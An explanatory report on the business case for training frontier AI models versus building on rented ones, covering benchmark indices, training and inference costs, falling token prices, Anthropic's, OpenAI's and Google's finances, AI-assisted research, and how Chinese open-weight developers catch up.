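# Training Frontier AI Models or Building on Other Companies' Models: The Business Case for Each

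## The capability frontier and the companies around it

A company that wants artificial intelligence in its products can train a general-purpose model itself or build on another company's model and pay by use. These are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. They learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by operating other programs (a model used this way is called an agent). Training the strongest models takes billions of dollars a year in computing, most of it spent before any customer pays. Building on another company's model costs little at the start, but the bill grows with every request and the supplier sets the price.

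The *capability frontier* is the level of the most capable models at a given time, and a *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or very near that level when it comes out. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that year, but three years later OpenAI's cheapest small model was much more capable.

### Measuring the frontier

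Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because after that all good models score close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the cost and progress of AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and each model a general capability C. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped function of the difference between capability and difficulty. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate all of these numbers together and place old and new models on the same scale, even if they have no benchmark in common.

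Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from March 2026, scores 146. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that step had improved by about 6 points a year.

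A second index comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which replaces its component tests more freely. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June. In September, after changing its tests, it listed the model at 50, although the model itself had not changed. Scores from this index can therefore be compared only with others from the same version.

Both indices share the faults of benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to the tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and its *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two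 at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Those two were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and in December 2026 their makers are the two companies most clearly at the frontier. Which of them ranks first is not very important, because a lead can be smaller than the uncertainty in the score. When Claude Fable 5 took the record in June with 162.5 points, Epoch AI gave it a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record, GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, was well within that range.

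Google is harder to place. It held the record as recently as November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, but by the summer of 2026 its best model was nearly eight points behind on Epoch's index, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the six highest scores that Artificial Analysis listed in September. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models in quick succession, and it has the money and chips to keep competing, so it seems fair to count it as near the frontier, though with less confidence than for Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese company Moonshot are close enough that one good release could change the order.

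### The layers of the business

Several businesses lie between a chip factory and a person typing a question, and a company deciding whether to train its own models is partly deciding which of them to be in.

| Layer | What it supplies | One company in it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Processors, buildings, electricity | Nvidia, which designs most of the chips |
| Model training | The finished model | Anthropic, maker of Claude |
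| API access | Metered use of a model by other companies' software | Amazon, whose cloud sells many developers' models |
| Middleware | Tools, data, permissions and a choice of model | OpenRouter, which passes requests to whichever model a customer picks |
| Applications | A product for a particular job | Cursor, a program for writing software |
| Distribution | Devices and default settings that reach users | Apple, through the iPhone |

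The bottom layer takes the most capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly the output of a large power station, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's margins are high enough that some chips other companies design for themselves give more computing per dollar.

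Most of the large companies belong in more than one row of the table. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains Gemini, sells access to it, and builds it into its search engine and Android phones. OpenAI trains models, sells them through an API, and runs ChatGPT, which competes with applications built on that API. In 2024 OpenAI had almost no computing capacity of its own. It trained and ran its models in data centres owned by Microsoft, which was also a competitor. Microsoft, as Epoch AI describes, licensed those models for its own Copilot products and resold them through its cloud.

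### What training costs

A developer pays to train a model before customers can use it, and can't recover that money if nobody does. Running the finished model, called inference, costs money for every answer, and that expense stops when customers leave. A company that rents a model pays for inference plus its supplier's margin, and contributes to training only through that margin.

Using press reports of Anthropic's accounts, Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the company had roughly $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion on inference, $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Sales therefore brought in more than the inference cost, but the remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the computing bill for research and training. OpenAI also spent more on research and training than on inference in 2024, $5 billion against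 $1.8 billion. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, spent $183 million on research and training in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on inference. A developer with few customers has few sales over which to spread the fixed cost of research and training.

Newspapers usually quote a narrower figure, the cost of the final training run, which is the one computation that produces the released model. For example, Epoch AI estimated this cost for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, by assuming a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, since all three values are unlikely to fall at the same end of their ranges, but the range is wide even though this is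 one of the better-documented runs.

*The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch's data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost had risen two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch's current figure is 3.5-fold a year. That fits its other measurements, in which the computation in a frontier run grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold. Dividing five by 1.5 gives cost growth of a little over threefold a year. The 3.5-fold figure fits less well with Poleg's chart, since growth at that rate from 2023 to mid-2026 would multiply the cost by about sixty. The most likely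 reason is that the chart can include only models for which Epoch has published a cost, and leading developers now disclose too little about many of their newest ones. The largest run in 2026 may well cost more than any in a public dataset.

These estimates leave out most of the cost of developing a model. Before the final run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that fail or are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs' share of research computing spending at about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from their stock-market listing documents, so they are more reliable than most numbers in this field, but the cost of each run is still an estimate.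 Salaries are an additional cost. In the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, research staff made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing the models they examined in detail.

This probably explains why much larger figures also circulate. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, has put the price of training one frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. Patel's figure came without a breakdown. It would be far above the estimates here if it covered only the final run, but about what Denain and Wu's ratios imply if it also covered the research behind that run.

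### Old capability gets cheap, new capability does not

When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 in late 2021, a million tokens (about 750,000 words) cost $60. Three years later, the same amount from a model of the same quality cost six cents, according to Watkins (2026) in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*. Estimates of how fast prices fall in general vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, counting all the tokens a model uses, and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found a thirteenfold fall a year. At the slowest of these rates, a task that costs a dollar today would cost 20 cents in a year and 4 cents in two, compared with 8 cents and less than a cent at the fastest.

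The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, released V4 Flash 0731 at the end of July 2026. It scored 154 on Epoch's index, about level with the frontier in December 2025. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced from Artificial Analysis shows it completing an average test task for under three cents. The models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3 per task.

Prices for the newest level of capability do not follow this curve. OpenAI's first reasoning model launched at $60 per million tokens, the same as GPT-3's starting price. In September 2026 OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times its predecessor's price (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Frontier models also compete on price, but on the cost of a finished task. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial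 Analysis' main index at about 40% of the cost per task.

Agents raise the bill by using more tokens. A chatbot answers a question with one call to a model, while an agent plans, calls tools, checks its work and tries again, resending everything it has read so far at each step. Watkins cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that agents use five to thirty times the tokens of an ordinary chat, and a study of eight frontier models in which programming tasks used about a thousand times as many. If the price of a unit of work falls from $1 to 10 cents while the job grows from one unit to fifty, the bill rises from $1 to $5. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers started using a programming agent at $500 to $2,000 each per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total.

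Bills may not keep rising for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one index of spending on language models had begun to fall. The trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the fall to a split between a few technology-heavy companies that buy frontier models and the rest of the economy, which uses cheaper ones. A business saves money by waiting if an older model can handle its tasks, but it has to keep paying for the newest models if its product needs their capabilities.

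### Lead, follow or rent

A company facing these costs has three choices. It can *lead*, paying for the research and training runs needed to stay at the frontier. It can *follow*, training its own models but reaching each level of capability some months after the leaders. Or it can *rent*, leaving general-purpose training to others and building on their models, either through an API or by downloading an open-weight model and running it. Many companies mix these, for example by renting the best model for hard requests and training small ones for routine work.

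Leading makes sense if there is a *first-mover advantage*, a benefit from arriving first that lasts after others arrive. In AI, the head start is short. On Epoch's index, Google has taken the record twice since reasoning models appeared, in March and November 2025, and OpenAI took it back after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. So if leading is profitable, the profit has to come from something that changes more slowly than test scores, such as customers' habits, long contracts, or a reputation for having the best model that lasts through the weeks when another company's model is better.

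*Fast following* means using discoveries that another company paid for. If a leader spends nine-tenths of its research computing on finding out what works, a follower could in principle skip much of that by learning the answer from published papers, hired staff or the leader's own outputs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in how companies divide their computing, but three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, which is consistent with needing fewer experiments, while Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by only about four months in the first half of 2026.

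Renting a model looks best for a company that owns strong *complements*. Complements are goods that people use together, and when one becomes cheap and plentiful, profit tends to move to whoever owns the other. Watkins gives the example of a hospital group with twenty years of patient records linked to outcomes. Its rivals can rent the same model but not those records. Licences, a sales network and a trusted brand work the same way. So does the ability to take responsibility, since a patient cannot sue a model for malpractice. This is a business-school professor's argument, not a measurement, and it assumes that model suppliers will not acquire such assets themselves.

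*Switching costs* determine how much power those suppliers have. Sending a request to a different model may take one changed line of code, but retesting every prompt, rebuilding the connections to company data and retraining staff takes much longer. Watkins thinks the leading labs are moving from selling tokens to selling agents and subscriptions to create these costs, because the models themselves lose value so fast. He advises customers to sign for no more than twelve months and to insist on being able to take their prompts and workflows with them. He thinks how much most buyers should spend on frontier models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. If the lag stays within a year, they should spend as little as they can. If it holds at eighteen months or more, companies will compete for access to the best model as they do for capital.

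## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: what leading earns and costs

The best evidence on what a company earns by leading is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Shareholders can sue over false statements in such a document, so its figures deserve more trust than OpenAI's, which come from journalists who have seen investor documents or spoken to people who have. Google publishes accounts, but they don't separate what its Gemini models earn from what its other products earn.

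### Sales and losses in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and $11.6 billion in the second quarter, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

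Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Two expenses account for most of the change. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which excludes the donation charge and share-based pay, was 15%, down from 19%.

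Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Of this, $94 billion is a non-cash accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into its shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for newer models and for business products. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites documents showing that the company's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, and still exceeded its revenue. Adding revenue and loss gives costs of about $16.8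 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, so costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
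| Annualised revenue, end of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales extended over a year. The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is, but it doesn't explain the difference in losses, because Anthropic then deducts the partner's cut as a cost.

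The gap in cash is just as wide. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent $482 million on capital expenditure, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). OpenAI burned $8.5 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited in Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026). It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 figure about 80% above the company's earlier forecast, so that forecast was presumably about $25 billion.

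OpenAI's plan depends on its revenue catching up with its spending. The company forecasts revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, as Dina reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). To reach the 2027 figure, its annualized revenue would have to average more than double the November 2026 level of about $50 billion. That level had not changed for two months, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

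These companies' models are about equally capable, but their adjusted margins were 124 percentage points apart, so being at the frontier doesn't determine whether a company makes money. The kind of customer probably matters a great deal. OpenAI serves a very large number of ChatGPT users who pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay more as they use more. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million each. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much.

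### Which sales depend on the best model

Customers pay for a frontier model when a cheaper one fails at the job. Most models are good enough to sort customer complaints or summarise a page, so the best one earns little extra for that work. It can earn more in coding agents, which carry out long chains of steps where one bad step can ruin the result.

If a programming task takes 200 steps and a single uncorrected error spoils it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 13% of such tasks (0.99²⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 37%. An improvement of half a percentage point per step therefore almost triples the number of tasks completed. Real agents correct many of their own mistakes, so the true difference is smaller, but it still grows with the length of the task. The better model also saves the customer the time an engineer would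 spend finding out what went wrong. This is why a company like Uber would pay so much for its engineers' agents when cheaper models exist.

Both leaders now sell such agents as well as the models inside other companies' agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, competes with some of Anthropic's customers. According to Dina's summary, Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's good third quarter to new models and a bigger push into agents, but also to aggressive price cuts. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

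Anthropic's slower third quarter looks like the same effect in reverse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and Claude Fable's data retention rules put some customers off. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but growth in October was about the same as before. Annualised revenue rose by $10 billion that month to $81 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is an increase of about 14%, which compounds to about 48% a quarter.

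OpenAI fits the theory less well. Its sales pace stayed flat in October and November, even though Astra matched its best rival at a lower cost per task. Large customers may take months to move their work, or the price cuts may have cancelled out the extra use. Either way, a strong model didn't bring in more revenue within weeks, which is often as long as a lead lasts.

### A profitable model inside a company that loses money

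In an August 2025 interview with John Collison on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an example to explain AI labs' losses. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 the model earns $200 million, but the lab spends $1 billion training the next one. In 2025 the second model earns $2 billion while the lab spends $10 billion on a third.

| Year | Spent on training | Earned by last year's model | Company's result |
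|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | – | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost, so each would be profitable as a separate business. The company's loss still grows tenfold in a year because its accounts combine the income from one model with the cost of a much larger one.

To generalize the example, let a model earn r times its training cost in the year after training, and let training costs grow by a factor of g each year. If last year's training cost was C, this year's profit is rC − gC, or (r − g)C. A single model pays for itself when r is greater than 1, but the company makes a profit only when r is greater than g. The lab in Amodei's example has r = 2 and g = 10, so it loses $0.8 billion in 2024, eight times the previous year's training cost of $0.1 billion. If its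 training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for training runs, it would lose 1.5 times the previous year's training cost.

If spending stops growing, g falls to 1 and the business looks very profitable. A lab that spent $1 billion in both 2024 and 2025 would take in $2 billion in 2025 and keep $1 billion. But this assumes that r stays at 2, and r depends on what other labs do. The price of a given level of capability falls at least fivefold a year, so if only one lab stopped increasing its spending, it would soon be selling something that many others sell for much less, and it couldn't easily earn that profit. Existing models would hold their value for longer if all the labs slowed down together, or if larger models stopped being better.

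A failed model does the most damage when spending is growing fastest. Suppose the $1 billion model earns only $200 million. The lab loses $800 million on that model. It is already paying $10 billion for the next one, so its loss for 2025 is $9.8 billion instead of $8 billion. It also has to raise money for that larger model just after the smaller one disappointed investors.

Amodei's numbers leave out the cost of running the model, which takes a large part of revenue. They also count only the final training run, although most research computing goes into experiments and unreleased models. Both omissions make leading look cheaper than it is. With these costs included, a model has to earn much more than its final training run cost to be profitable.

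Anthropic's accounts show its revenue growing faster than its spending on computing. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of computing costs, or $2.08 per dollar by Tully's calculation. Its spending kept growing, but sales more than doubled in three months, faster than a company can usually add data centres. The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing in the following quarter was part of the cost of that growth.

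### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

In Amodei's example the lab can decide each year whether to train a larger model. Anthropic has since given up much of that freedom by signing contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), it had commitments of $900.9 billion by November 2026, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Associated Press puts the amount due within twelve months at $70 billion. Tully examined seven of the largest contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, or about $441 billion. It has to pay for that capacity even if it doesn't need it.

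Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment and can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would quickly reduce its margins, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

The commitments up to 2030 average roughly $106 billion a year. To keep the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need about $220 billion in annual revenue, or 2.7 times its pace in October 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions. At October's growth rate, revenue would reach that level in less than a year. If growth stopped, the bills would exceed the company's revenue well before 2030.

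Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares in November. Together these would cover a little over two years of the average commitment. The company also wants to lower the cost of each unit of computing. It has so far rented complete data centres, but it now plans to buy the chips and equipment for some of them itself. Chips and equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. Buying them directly avoids paying a supplier's margin, but it also raises Anthropic's capital expenditure from very little to a lot.

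OpenAI is more financially constrained. In December it was still trying to raise $20 billion, less than half of the cash it expects to use up in 2026, and had given investors more time to decide. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so it pays more to borrow. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing a leaked financial statement, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs, more than OpenAI's entire revenue, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

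### Google can spread the cost

Google trains Gemini once, uses it across its own products and its cloud, and licenses it to other companies, including Apple for Siri. OpenAI and Anthropic have to recover their research costs from people who pay for AI, while Google can recover part of its own from advertising and from products that customers already buy. Gemini may therefore be worth its cost to Google even if sales of the model alone would never cover it.

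Google also avoids much of Nvidia's margin by using its own chips, TPUs, and it rents its data centres to competitors. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud was $121.3 billion in November 2026, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier, and makes up more than an eighth of all Anthropic's commitments. If Anthropic takes customers from Gemini, Google loses model sales but sells more computing.

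This gives Google time to catch up. Its best model was about seven months behind the record in the summer of 2026, which would be dangerous for a company with nothing else to sell. Google could keep paying for research from its other income, and at the end of June it was one of only two non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic. The arrangement also has drawbacks. Google can't train Gemini on chips that are busy serving Anthropic. A search engine that answers a question directly may also show fewer advertisements than one that sends people to other websites, so a better Gemini could reduce the income that pays for it. Outsiders can now check whether Claude earns back its cost, but they can't do the same for Gemini because its benefits are spread across the company.

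### AI that helps to build the next AI

So far, labs seem to have to keep spending to stay ahead, but one argument is that a lead will start to grow by itself. AI research consists largely of writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the newest models do all of these well. A lab with the best model can use it to build a better one sooner, then use that one to build the next. If this works, a lead of a few months could grow until no follower can catch up, and a lab might reasonably accept years of losses to be ahead when that growth starts.

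Anthropic's prospectus is partly built on the idea of "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz reads this as the company's core business plan and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. In the amended November filing, according to Rijo, Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, a threshold in its safety rules.

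Outside measurements show that models have become much better at this kind of work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, covers mostly software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

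At that rate, a follower four months behind, about the lag of open-weight models in early 2026, would have a horizon a little under half as long as the leader's. When the leader's model can handle a 27-hour task, the follower's would manage one of about 12 hours.

Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In each, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. The study compared the model with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as those best attempts, so it needed about 43% of the computing to get equally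 far. Model efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best model of December 2025 would have had only about a quarter of the human experts' efficiency.

A saving of this size would be worth billions of dollars a year if it carried over to the labs' own experiments. Eight tasks are too few to show that it does. Real research programmes last longer and have less clearly defined goals, and some ideas that work at small scale fail in a large training run.

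Neither study measures the distance between companies, which the argument depends on. METR's trend follows the best models from any lab, so it would look the same whether one lab were pulling away or five were moving together. Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5, the model that beat the experts, so other developers can use it to plan their experiments too, within its terms of use. A follower with little computing power may need the saving more than the leader does.

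If AI assistance doubled every lab's speed, Google's seven-month gap would shrink to three and a half months. A lead widens only if the leader's AI assistance is better than what its followers can get, by enough to outweigh what they learn by copying. There is no public evidence of this yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept overtaking each other through 2026 while both used their own models for research. The forecast in Anthropic's filing might change that, but it concerns future models, which Anthropic had reason to mention because it was about to sell shares.

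### The strongest models are not always for sale

A leading lab can keep its assistant better than everyone else's by not selling it. Labs usually have a new model for some time before releasing it because they need to test it. In December 2026, the leading labs have stronger models than any customer can buy, and their own researchers can use them.

In April 2026 Anthropic went beyond the usual delay and decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before others exploited them.

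Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. Its practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear. On that trend, other models would have matched its exploiting skill by about November. Seven months is a long time in this business, but the estimate covers only one part of cybersecurity and doesn't show that Mythos was as far ahead at programming or research in general.

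The restriction was also fairly short for most purposes. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has also been available since November as Mythos 5.2, the same model without the strongest of those safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use it. A security company that builds on Claude therefore needs Anthropic's approval as well as money to use Mythos 5.2, and a competitor with approval could offer a service that a company without it can't.

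Holding back Mythos did not visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026, even though the restriction covered most of it. Customers evidently found enough to buy among the models Anthropic did sell. For the same reason, most companies that rent models probably lost little by waiting two months for Mythos, unless their product was computer security.

### Price cuts and cheaper models

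The case for leading is weakest where customers no longer need the best model. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues in *A Change in AI Strategy* that models are becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly by price. Most of the figures come from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense-tracking software, so they describe Ramp's customers and not the whole market.

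Among those customers, frontier models' share of all tokens fell from 53% in August 2026 to the mid-40s, as companies made smaller and cheaper models their default. Token use had risen by 50% since July and prices had fallen by 41%, which implies that spending was about 11% lower than in July (1.5 × 0.59). Even the 1% of companies that use AI most spent 9.7% less in August than in July, though they still spent $7,205 per employee per month.

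A falling share of tokens is less serious for the leaders than it sounds. Total use grew so much that the number of frontier tokens probably still rose. Frontier tokens also cost far more than others. If they cost ten times as much, a fall from 53% to 45% of tokens would reduce their share of spending only from about 92% to 89%. The fall in average prices may partly reflect the same shift in use rather than a separate change, because the average drops when customers move to a cheaper model, even if no supplier changes its prices.

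Suppliers did change their prices, though. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%, so customers would have to use over five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the price cuts took away about a tenth of the growth Anthropic would otherwise have had. At least up to September, price competition was a noticeable cost but far from enough to make leading pointless.

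Some of the leaders' own decisions support Tunguz's view. OpenAI has agreed with Baseten, a company that runs models for others, to resell open-weight models. Elon Musk has said the Grok assistant will use whichever model suits a task best, including other companies' models. Tunguz concludes that profit will go to whoever controls the product people use and can send each request to the cheapest adequate model, rather than to the lab whose model scores slightly better. As evidence, Tunguz cites OpenAI's rise to annualised revenue of about $70 billion after the price cuts. But OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $50 billion, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew in October.

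Companies can move routine requests to cheap models and still pay high prices for agents that do difficult work. But much of this year's difficult work will be routine next year. A leader whose customers mainly use its models for difficult work therefore has to keep finding new tasks they will pay for, at least as fast as the old ones become cheap.

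## Chinese open-weight developers: how followers catch up

Using AI for difficult work becomes cheap when other companies learn to build models that can do it. In 2026, the most successful of these followers are Chinese. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM) all train general-purpose models and publish the weights of many of them.

Chinese open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 on Epoch's capability index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and, much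 less certainly, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. If so, Moonshot reached nearly the same level with about 9% of the computing.

### What followers can learn from others

Followers save money partly by using research that their competitors publish. As a language model works through a text, it stores data on every earlier token, and for long texts this data fills the chips' memory. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to compress it, multi-head latent attention (MLA). Moonshot later combined MLA with its own method that needs less memory, Kimi Delta Attention, in a research model called Kimi Linear. According to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of such designs in very small models, Moonshot got the best results for a given amount of computing with three layers of Delta Attention to each layer of MLA. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has almost the same ratio, with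 69 Delta Attention layers and 24 layers of a modified MLA (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card). Moonshot thus took part of the design from a competitor and tested the combination before paying for its largest model.

The leaders can read the same papers, so published methods lower everyone's costs and don't close the gap by themselves.

Knowing that something can be done also saves money, even without instructions. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed the first such model, o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek still had to work out a method, but it already knew that the idea could work. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, came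 fairly close to reproducing it within seven months.

Even with this help, a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept working. Leading developers also copy each other, and they do it faster than followers. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

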